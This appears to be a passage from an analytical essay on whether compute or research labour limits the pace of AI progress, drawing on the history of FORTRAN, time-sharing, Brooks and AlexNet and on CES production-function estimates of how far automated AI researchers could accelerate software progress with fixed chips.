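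Companies also have their own interests. Sutskever was asking for GPUs when he wrote about big experiments, and labs now raise enormous sums to buy chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* interpreted the June report as a case for more compute. But the same companies sell coding agents, so they also have a reason to claim that engineering used to be the bottleneck and that their product removes it. Individuals can also hope for a particular answer. One of Forethought's interviewees was glad to hear that others expected compute to be a bottleneck, because he or she found the idea of runaway progress from software alone "terrifying".

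The testimony still has some value. Most of these distortions were present in both 2024 and 2026, so they can't easily explain why researchers' complaints have shifted from coding to review and decisions. That shift probably reflects a real change in how researchers spend their time. It is weaker evidence about whether people or chips now matter more, because researchers have complained about chips all along.

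Records of what labs do would help more than researchers' own accounts. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how their researchers divide their time, how the companies distribute compute, and how much of their research budget goes to capital. They suggest reading these measures together because each has flaws.

According to OpenAI, it found signs in August 2026 that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed GPUs, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

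If OpenAI had lacked experiments ready to run, many of those chips would have stood idle. The episode therefore suggests that the company had plenty of work waiting, and it fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of engineers to write experiments. But the figures show only how many chips were in use, and researchers might fill free chips with low-value jobs as readily as with good ones.

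## What the history of computing shows about machines, programmers and ideas

OpenAI's researchers refilled most of a large block of freed chips within a week, which is some evidence that they had been short of compute. The history of computing offers similar evidence over a longer period. Several times since the 1950s, a new tool or machine relieved a clear shortage of one resource, and people found out what limited them next.

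### FORTRAN and the cost of programmers

Programmers in the early 1950s wrote a computer's elementary instructions one at a time, as numbers or in a shorthand called assembly language. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, Hopper (1955) divided every computing job into analysis, programming, coding, debugging, the production run and evaluation. She hoped machines could take over much of the coding, but said they couldn't help with the analysis.

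The economics favoured anything that saved programmers' time. Backus (1981), who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that the programmers at a computing centre in 1954 usually cost at least as much as the computer, and that between a quarter and a half of the computer's time went on debugging. If programmers and computer cost the same and debugging takes half the computer's time, programming and debugging take up three quarters of the budget. Backus expected this share to grow as computers got cheaper.

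FORTRAN, which translates mathematical formulas into machine instructions, took about 18 person-years to build and reached users in April 1957. Few of them had expected it to work. Earlier tools of this kind had made programs run five or ten times slower, and programmers had come to believe that nobody could automate efficient programming. Some promoters had added to the doubt by crediting clumsy clerical systems with almost human understanding. Machine time was also still too expensive to waste for the sake of saving labour. Backus thought users might well reject FORTRAN if its programs ran at half the speed of handwritten ones, so his team put most of its effort into efficiency.

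*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours. He thought that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time to debug. Organisations that kept records provided better evidence. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) reports figures from the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract. Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors' research laboratories, gives the company's figures in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*.

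| Where | What fell | By a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Service Bureau Corporation | Cost of each working instruction | 4 |
| Users of the IBM 704 computer | Elapsed time for programming | Often 10 |
| General Motors | Programming and coding effort, leaving out analysis | 5 to 10 |
| General Motors | Cost of people and computer for a typical program | 2.5 |

The two General Motors figures are consistent if programming had made up between two thirds and three quarters of the total cost and other costs stayed the same. A five- to tenfold cut in programming effort would then lower the total 2.5-fold. Backus had estimated a similar share before FORTRAN existed. By Amdahl's law, even free programming would have cut the total only three- or fourfold.

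General Motors didn't keep the savings for long, because its programs grew larger and more complex until comparisons with the old costs stopped making sense. The laboratories had 15 to 20 full-time programmers, and FORTRAN let people in other groups write programs too. Ryckman estimated that the computer's workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have under the old methods.

The machine then became the problem. It often couldn't run long enough without an error to finish a large program, and compiling, testing and recompiling anything longer than 300 to 400 statements usually cost too much. In 1958, a second version of FORTRAN largely solved the cost problem by letting programmers compile a program in pieces, so better engineering made up for some of the missing machine time.

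FORTRAN also changed what researchers attempted. According to Backus, people were soon using it for early AI, including a chess program and one that proved theorems in geometry. The geometry program was expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions, and some of these researchers felt they could hardly have written such programs if they had also had to worry about machine code. Easier programming made AI research possible on a new scale, but the field still advanced slowly for decades because it lacked good methods, data and, as later became clear, computing power.

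### Waiting for the machine

FORTRAN did little to shorten the wait for results. Under *batch processing*, programmers handed in decks of punched cards, and operators ran the jobs one after another. Results could take hours, and might be just an error message about a missing comma. Under *time-sharing*, a computer switches rapidly between many people at terminals, so each can get an answer within seconds.

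One argument for time-sharing came from Licklider's attempt to record his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He reports in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, when he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, he spent several hours converting the results to a common measure and then saw the answer in seconds.

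If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, Licklider could have got through the same work up to 6.7 times as fast. He may have lost more by not trying some problems at all, since he wrote that he had been choosing problems, to an embarrassing extent, by whether the clerical work was feasible. A time diary doesn't show that loss because it only covers the work he did. The diary was also limited to one person, and he stopped trying to record everything when he noticed that keeping records had become his main activity.

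Licklider wanted to work with a computer as he would with a colleague. But large computers were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so they would have to divide their time among many users. Sharing used up some of the machine's capacity, and critics doubted that it was worth the money. Some feared that quick answers would make programmers lazy.

Sackman, Erikson and Grant's *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* reports an experiment at System Development Corporation, a Californian software company. Twelve experienced programmers each debugged one program at a terminal and another by submitting written requests and waiting two hours for each result. One program evaluated equations that a user typed in, and the other found a path through a maze.

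| Average per programmer | Equations, two-hour wait | Equations, terminal | Maze, two-hour wait | Maze, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of debugging | 50.2 | 34.5 | 12.3 | 4.0 |
| Seconds of computer time | 907 | 1,266 | 191 | 229 |

On the equations program, six extra minutes of computer time saved nearly 16 hours of a programmer's time, but the hours in the table include time spent waiting. Eight two-hour waits would account for the whole saving, and a programmer with other work to do during them would have lost much less time. The difference in hours was statistically significant only after adjustments, including one for how fast each person coded. Lampson's main complaint in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* was that an earlier paper on the experiment did not examine what its numbers meant.

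Later comparisons found smaller savings. *Interactive Programming* (Reaser and Carrow, 1975), a report for the US Army, lists ten. In the median study, time-sharing reduced programmers' hours by a factor of only 1.2, while batch processing reduced computer time by a factor of 1.8. *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science* (Sackman, 1973) describes one of the ten, an Air Force Academy experiment in which 415 cadets worked through twelve standard problems on the same computer. Batch users needed slightly fewer hours, although the students preferred terminals. Hours don't measure the quality of the solutions, however. In an MIT experiment, the two systems cost about the same, but people with time-sharing reached much better solutions.

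The Army then ran its own trial on 51 ordinary programming tasks in 1974. With time-sharing, programmers took about half as many hours per line of code (0.46, against 0.94 with batch processing), and each line cost 37% less despite the extra equipment. The programmers using batch processing had spent about 16% of their time on things like walking to the computer centre. Eliminating that would make them only about 1.2 times as productive, so most of the improvement came from something else. Easier editing may have helped, but the two groups also had different tasks, and the batch group's may have been harder.

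The Army's programmers had one time-sharing terminal for every seven people, and at busy times the system could take minutes to respond. They mostly edited their programs at the terminal, ran them in the background and did other work until the results came back, which wasn't quite how the promoters of time-sharing had imagined it would be used.

These studies are a fair guide to how a shorter queue for chips would affect AI researchers, but a poor one to the effect of shorter experiments. Time-sharing mostly removed the wait before a calculation that itself took seconds or minutes, whereas a large training run takes weeks even if it starts at once.

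### Brooks on late projects and essential difficulty

Fred Brooks based his warning about adding people to late projects on his time managing OS/360, an enormous IBM operating system that was very late. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) gives an example. Three people have four months for a job estimated at 12 person-months, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. That leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. The newcomers need a month of training from one of the original three, while the other two complete two person-months of work. Five people then have one month to do seven person-months of work, and they have also lost time dividing up the job again.

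A lab could easily repeat this by adding new staff to a troubled training run. Adding AI agents would be less risky because they wouldn't need the month of training, though dividing up the work would still take effort.

Brooks's second argument, about tools, comes from his essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which separates two kinds of difficulty in software. *Accidental* difficulty comes from the tools of the day, such as awkward languages and slow machines. *Essential* difficulty comes from the problem itself: deciding exactly what the software must do and designing a structure that does it. Brooks pointed out that removing all the accidental work would make programmers ten times as productive only if that work took up at least nine tenths of their effort. He didn't believe it still did, and he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

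Brooks credited languages like FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity and time-sharing with a smaller one. His reasoning implies that each new tool tends to help less than the one before. Suppose a job takes 80 hours of accidental work and 20 of essential work. A tool that makes the accidental part five times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 36, making the whole job 2.8 times as fast. A second such tool cuts it to about 23 hours, a further speedup of 1.6 times, and a third increases the speed by only 12%.

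The prediction held up well, and the argument is still a good reason not to expect too much of AI that only writes code faster. But Brooks assumed that people would do the essential part. An AI agent that chooses experiments is working on that part too, and on problems with a clear score the best models already do it about as well as experts. The nine-tenths rule doesn't limit the gains from a tool that speeds up both kinds of work.

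Most code for experiments also has less essential difficulty than the software Brooks had in mind. It doesn't have to satisfy thousands of customers or stay in use for twenty years, and researchers can delete it once they have the result. The software that trains a lab's largest models is an exception, because it is about as complicated as anything Brooks managed and many people depend on it.

Brooks's remedy for essential difficulty was to find and train great designers. In 1975 he had cited the System Development Corporation experiment as evidence that the best programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Its most quoted figure, 28 to 1, compares someone who took 170 hours to debug the equations program with someone who took 6. But that range includes both people who worked at terminals and people who had to wait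 two hours for each result, and they didn't all use the same programming language. Shape of Code, a blog about data on software development, notes that the measurements were also very uncertain. The figure also measures only speed at debugging, and people who debug quickly don't necessarily have good judgement about what to build.

### Neural networks before and after AlexNet

Neural network research turned out to be limited mainly by computing power, though few people could tell at the time. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's networks, on an IBM 704 in 1958. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which is still the standard way to train a network. Networks were reading cheques for banks by the late 1990s, but other methods usually did better on harder problems, and most researchers lost interest.

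In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland gave the clearest sign that the old methods had lacked only compute. They used ordinary backpropagation to train a large but plain network to read handwritten digits, and ran it on a graphics processor, a chip designed for video games. The network's error rate of 0.35% was a record.

AlexNet followed in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained it on two gaming chips for five to six days and entered it in a contest to name the objects in photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The three researchers predicted in their paper that faster chips and bigger datasets alone would improve the results further.

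AlexNet needed more than chips, however. The network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, a collection that had existed for only a few years. Krizhevsky wrote fast software for the chips himself, and the team used newer training methods, one of which made a small test network learn several times faster. Someone also had to take a risk on an approach that most of the field had dropped. Suitable chips had been on sale for years, so the delay was partly due to a lack of the engineering to use them and the judgement to try.

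Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the training compute of notable AI systems had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months since. Over ten years, the earlier rate produces a 64-fold increase and the later rate about a millionfold one. People who knew how to use that compute also became more valuable. In 2013 Google bought the start-up that AlexNet's creators had founded, reportedly for $44 million, although it had no products.

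Engineering time still limited many researchers years after AlexNet. In a Stanford contest that began in late 2017, teams competed to train a standard image-recognition network quickly and cheaply. In less than a year, the best time fell from ten days to 18 minutes and the lowest cost from $1,112 to $14. Part of the improvement came from using newer chips and more of them, but the time on a single Google processor also fell from twelve and a half hours to under three. The main techniques were already known, but hardly anyone had put in the work to use them. This suggests that for many researchers, an engineer's week was worth more than the chip time it would have saved.

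### The bitter lesson and the record of algorithms

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, he writes, which helps at first, but over the long run these systems lose to general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs built around expert understanding. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

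Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is mostly advice about which ideas to pursue, though people often take it to mean that compute matters and ideas don't. Somebody still has to find the methods that keep improving as compute grows, and many methods don't. Sutton was also writing about decades, over which computing became vastly cheaper. A lab's stock of chips is almost fixed for the next three months, so the lab may well gain more from another good engineer than from growth in compute.

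In some older fields, better algorithms did as much as faster machines, or more. The most famous case is linear programming, a method of finding the best plan within a set of constraints. According to a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, the mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000, for a combined speedup of about 43 million.

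This was a single, unusually favourable problem. Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields, including chess and the factoring of large numbers, found that gains from algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. In 2021, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson found that about half of 113 families of algorithms had improved little or not at all. For problems of moderate size, though, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved at least as much as hardware. In image recognition, better methods cut the compute needed to reach a fixed standard 44-fold over seven years, while the usual trend in chips would have cut the cost only about 11-fold.

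These figures show that progress from ideas can match progress from hardware, but not how much computing power researchers needed to find the ideas. Someone with a new method for linear programming could test it on an ordinary computer, on problems as large as the ones customers wanted solved. An AI lab can rely on small tests only where results on small models predict results on large ones. The older fields are a reasonable guide to improvements that work equally well at every scale, but are of very little use for judging improvements that don't.

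### Where the comparisons break down

Earlier tools never took over a whole job. A compiler did the coding, but a person still had to analyse the problem, notice when the output was wrong and decide what to do about it. That is largely why General Motors cut its costs by a factor of only 2.5. AI agents now do some of the work at all six of Hopper's stages, including the analysis, which she thought a computer couldn't help with. The modest overall gains from past tools are therefore good evidence about AI that speeds up one stage, but rather weak evidence about AI that could do nearly all of them.

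Software products also differ from experiments. A payroll program is useful as soon as it works, so it makes some sense to measure progress in lines of code or cost per instruction. An experiment is useful only for what somebody learns from it, and researchers usually learn less from the tenth variation on an idea than from the first. Ten times as much code could therefore yield much less than ten times as much research, even with plenty of chips.

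When one shortage eased, people found more use for the other resources, and this pattern seems likely to carry over to AI research. Cheaper programming filled General Motors' computer with work, programmers at terminals usually used more machine time, and faster chips made a few experienced researchers worth a fortune. If the pattern holds, cheap AI engineering should make chips and good judgement more valuable to a lab, but it may not do the same for human engineers. Programmers stayed in demand after FORTRAN because people still had to write the larger programs, whereas a lab could give much of the extra work to more AI agents.

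Time may also matter more to AI labs than it did to General Motors, which could add computing power gradually as its workload grew. By the late 1970s it had three large IBM systems, and FORTRAN programs still made up half of their load. A lab whose agents suddenly propose three times as many experiments can't wait twenty years for enough computing power to run them all. Until it gets more chips, it has to use less compute per experiment or choose more selectively which to run.

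## How far labour can replace compute

A lab that can't get more chips can replace some compute with labour by fixing wasteful code, stopping weak runs early or choosing better tests. It is much less clear how long this could continue if AI kept adding labour while the stock of chips stayed the same. Economists have long studied the same question about workers and machines in factories, and much of the argument about AI research uses their formulas.

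### Production functions

A *production function* is a formula for the output from a given set of inputs. Here the output, Y, is the pace of algorithmic progress. The inputs are experiment compute, K, and labour, L, which covers all thinking and engineering by people or AI. We measure all three relative to today, so each now equals 1.

The best-known production function takes its name from Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who published it in 1928:

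Y = K^α · L^(1−α)

α (alpha) is the weight of compute and lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.5, 1% more of either input raises output by about 0.5%, and a lab that loses half its chips can keep its old pace by doubling its labour. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, so fixed compute never sets a ceiling.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES, allows for other possibilities:

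Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

ρ (rho) determines how easily one input replaces the other. At its highest value, 1, the inputs are interchangeable and simply add up. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into Cobb–Douglas. Below 0, the inputs are complements, and fixed compute does set a ceiling. At extremely negative values a lab needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs one driver for each bus on the road.

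Economists usually report the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), instead of ρ:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

σ describes how firms respond to prices. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that keeps its costs as low as possible will use σ% more compute per worker. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and labour grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. Under Cobb–Douglas, progress speeds up by a factor of the square root of 10, or 3.2. If ρ is −0.2, then L^ρ is 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. The average of 1 and 0.63 is 0.815, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives a speed-up of 2.8 times. The table gives the speed-up for other cases.

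| ρ | σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceilings arise because, when ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. The ceiling is then 0.5^(1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ is −0.2 and 2 when ρ is −1.

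As labour grows, compute becomes the tighter limit. At the start, 1% more of either input raises output by about 0.5%. After labour has grown tenfold with ρ at −1, another 1% of labour adds only 0.09%, while 1% more compute adds 0.91%. With ρ at −0.2, the figures are 0.39% and 0.61%, so compute is again the tighter limit, but extra labour is still well worth having.

### The compute objection

Tom Davidson co-published a report arguing that AI might set off runaway software progress without any new hardware. He then set out what he considered the best objection to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection is that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments need compute. Once every experiment is as efficient as possible, more researchers would add nothing. Ideas also get harder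 to find, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips would then slow down.

The more precise version puts numbers into the CES formula. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. That makes ρ about −0.4 and the ceiling between 5 and 6. No number of AI researchers, however intelligent, could then push the pace of software progress above that ceiling. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models labour markets in developing countries, cites a later estimate by the same economists of 0.5 to 0.7, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 5. The full range of ρ that Davidson had heard of, −1.2 to −0.15, gives ceilings from about 2 to 100.

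### Davidson's reasons for expecting a higher ceiling

Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind these estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas automation might multiply a lab's labour by thousands. In the table, doubling labour gives a speed-up of between 1.33 and 1.41 for every value of ρ listed, so data covering a doubling can hardly distinguish between curves that are very far apart when labour increases much more.

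Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms with a sudden surplus of labour are short of machines at first, but later invent ways of working that suit the new mix. That may take a factory decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, because they would need experiments to find out which new ways of working were effective.

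The factory data also describe more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was six times. This is a good reason to expect large gains, but it doesn't quite answer the objection, because the formula treats a better researcher as more L, and no amount of L raises the ceiling. Better researchers raise it only if they learn more from each chip-hour, which has the same effect as increasing K. If better judgement doubled what a lab learned from its chips, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would rise from 5.7 to about 11.

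Better algorithms can increase K in the same way. A lab whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs doubles output whatever the value of ρ, so the acceleration can continue even if labour and compute are strong complements.

A sceptic can argue that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that these still take a lot of compute as models grow. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. He later said he wasn't confident that the number had fallen at individual labs. A lab that always uses half its compute for tests a thousandth the size of its largest run can keep running the same number of them as its models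 grow.

He also objects to the form of the formula. If research inputs are complements, the scarcest one limits the pace of research. But he argues that a lab can improve its models in several ways, such as smaller tests, better-designed experiments, better software around an existing model, or model-generated training data. Research can get past the limit if any one of these works without much extra compute.

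Finally, Davidson doubts the ceilings themselves. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, partly because of what AI researchers told him they could do with abundant labour. Forethought's 2024 interviews with researchers give this view only limited support. Several expected 900 times the labour to make overall progress about three times as fast, which by the two-thirds rule means algorithmic progress would be about four times as fast. For the same increase in labour, the CES formula with equal weights gives an algorithmic speed-up of 4.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 10 at ρ = −0.2.

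Davidson concludes that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He expects limited compute to do little to block runaway progress early on, but thinks it could well block it after labour has grown by several factors of ten. Even within that range, the value of ρ matters fairly early, since a thousand times the labour gives a speed-up of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

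There is a little direct evidence on how much compute extra care can save. *ComputeWise* (2026) gave AI research agents nine tasks on a simulated GPU that replays recorded runs. Across 148 attempts, the GPU spent 52% of its time on necessary work, 22% on unnecessary work and 26% idle. A perfectly careful agent could have done the tasks with about half the GPU time. That is a large saving, but once a lab has eliminated this waste, extra care can't save any more. The results also overstate the usual waste, because the benchmark kept only tasks on which waste persisted.

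More thinking may also save some compute. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking while each experiment ran, until the experiment finished or it had written at least 200,000 tokens. This version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary one (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18), but its total cost was 53% higher. Because the interval includes 1, the extra thinking may not have helped.

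### An estimate from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI labs instead of factories. Their method uses the way firms respond to prices. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, a lab will use about three times as much compute per worker, and so will spend less on compute for every dollar of wages. If σ is 2, it will use a hundred times as much and spend ten times more on compute for every dollar of wages. The equation is

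ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of a unit of compute. The constant can differ from lab to lab.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and provide 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. Staff numbers come from the data company PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where those exist, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu took compute prices from GPU rental rates and adjusted them for chip speed.

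Figures for experiment compute were the hardest to find. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 research compute at a third of its training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

Their first version of the estimate treats compute as the input to research. The second replaces it with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

E = x · (research compute / training compute)

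x allows for learning from smaller tests. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth the size of the largest, x is 1,000. This version adds the lab's training compute to the equation as a second explanation for how much compute it uses per worker. The two versions give opposite answers:

| Data used | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
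| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative elasticity of substitution (σ) makes no economic sense, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labs need researchers and large experiments in fixed proportions. If labour and compute have equal weights, ten times as much labour with the same compute would make research about 4.6 times as fast if σ were 2.58, and no faster if σ were zero.

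The answer reverses because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Imagine a lab whose staff and wages never change. The price of compute falls tenfold, while the lab's largest training run and its research compute both grow a thousandfold. Measured in compute, this gives a σ of 3, so compute looks like a very good substitute for labour. But a near-frontier experiment now needs a thousand times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs a hundred times as much. The lab still runs as many of these experiments as before, despite their higher price. This gives a σ of 0 when measured in experiments, which suggests that labour can't replace them.

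The choice between these versions therefore depends on whether researchers need larger experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. This favours the second version, but less than it seems to, because they calculated research compute from training compute. Any error in one series is therefore also in the other and makes the two look more closely related than they are.

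The fixed ratio causes another problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments changes only through x. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with wages and chip prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The ratio is also doubtful, because in Epoch AI's breakdown for 2024, the final runs of released models made up well under half of OpenAI's research compute.

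The first version has better data, but its main result is less robust than it looks. Calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar to the others, although the dividing line in their model is 1.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, AI that can replace human researchers could plausibly set off runaway software progress with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, this could happen only if proportional improvements got easier to find as algorithms improved, in which case human researchers alone would eventually have produced runaway progress. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. However, their model holds the research compute input fixed, so it leaves out Davidson's point that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

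### Whether today's inputs are in balance

All the ceilings so far assume that labour and compute matter equally today. A reader of Davidson's essay objected by imagining a world with our chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median lab employee but thinks ten times more slowly. An economist in that world could take ρ = −0.4, assume equal weights and calculate that unlimited labour would speed up progress less than sixfold. But real labs, with thousands of faster people, get far more than six times as much done as Bob would.

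The formula can also understate the gains from more compute. If all of today's researchers had only an abacus, the formula with equal weights would imply that modern chips could speed up AI research by less than a factor of six.

Davidson replied that people in those worlds would know their inputs were out of balance. Bob couldn't use the chips he already had, so nobody would pay for more. Real labs pay very high salaries and their researchers keep asking for compute, which suggests both inputs are valuable at the margin. He therefore thinks equal weights are roughly right, though probably not exactly.

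"Roughly right" leaves a lot of room, because the ceiling is very sensitive to the starting point. If 1% more compute would now raise the pace of progress by s%, and 1% more labour would add the rest of 1%, then

ceiling = s^(1/ρ)

| Gain from 1% more compute today | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1,024 | 32 | 4 |
| 0.50% | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 0.67% | 7.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.75% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

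The ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research is high when a lab is short of labour, even if labour and compute are fairly strong complements, because the lab's chips have a lot of unused potential. The ceiling is low if the lab is already short of compute, so knowing which input limits the lab today is nearly as important for estimating it as knowing ρ.

Spending gives a rough estimate of s. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a lab minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals the gain from 1% more of it. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were around a third of the cost of training models. If nearly all the rest went on compute, s is about 0.67, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 is less than 8 instead of 32.

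I would be wrong to lean heavily on that figure, and so would a forecaster.

Labs that grow this quickly probably don't balance their spending precisely, and the estimate covers a period before AI agents did much of the work. Salaries are also a poor guide to the value of much faster researchers, because no lab could hire them.

More compute doesn't seem to help some AI research agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight of its research projects with the coding agent Codex on eight H100s instead of slower A6000 chips. The average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The agents designed their experiments too poorly to benefit from better hardware. Automated reviewers are generous to papers written by agents, but that shouldn't affect the comparison between chips much.

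### The growth of compute since AlexNet

The same reader also used the slow-corporation essay's argument from history, but compared the growth of both inputs. The reader estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold in the 13 years since AlexNet, and labour perhaps a hundredfold after allowing for the penalty for working in parallel. If the two were strong complements, such uneven growth should have left one of them almost worthless.

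If ρ is −0.4 and the inputs had equal weight in 2012, the formula implies that 1% more compute would now speed up progress by only about 0.004%, and labs would be wasting nearly all the money they spend on chips. If the inputs have equal weight today instead, 1% more labour would have sped up progress by only 0.004% in 2012, which is hard to reconcile with how much AlexNet depended on Krizhevsky's software. With ρ at −0.2, both figures are about 0.06%, which is still low but less absurd.

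Labs also spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, whereas that share would have shrunk if labour and compute were strong complements. Davidson found this a fairly compelling argument against the simple formula, and it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

Davidson thought the argument much weaker if the input is near-frontier experiments, whose number may have fallen since 2012, while effective labour has grown perhaps tenfold by his estimate. If the inputs were in balance at the start and ρ is −0.4, 1% more labour would now add about 0.28% to research output, and 1% more experiments about 0.72%. Large experiments would be the tighter limit, but more labour would still help, which Davidson considers roughly realistic. This version also explains the spending on compute, because a lab has to buy far more each year to run the same number of large experiments.

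The thought experiment about a lab with very slow staff is harder to reconcile with this version of the theory. If large experiments and labour are strong complements, such a lab should gain almost nothing from extra chips, because its staff couldn't prepare enough experiments to use them. Davidson doubts this, because the staff could run every test at full size or let a program search through thousands of designs. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence through a huge number of trials with no researchers. He thinks a defender of the theory could still insist that the extra chips would be useless, but that this would be an awkward position.

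The history is therefore strong evidence that raw compute and labour are not strong complements. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that large experiments limit the pace of research. That still depends mainly on how well small tests predict what happens in large models.

### What would settle the question

No estimate published in 2026 has resolved the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but takes the figure from an earlier Epoch AI model. The figure also measures something different, namely how well the compute that runs AI researchers can replace human researchers. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so his finding that runaway progress occurs in 49% of simulations is not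 evidence about whether a shortage of experiments would prevent it.

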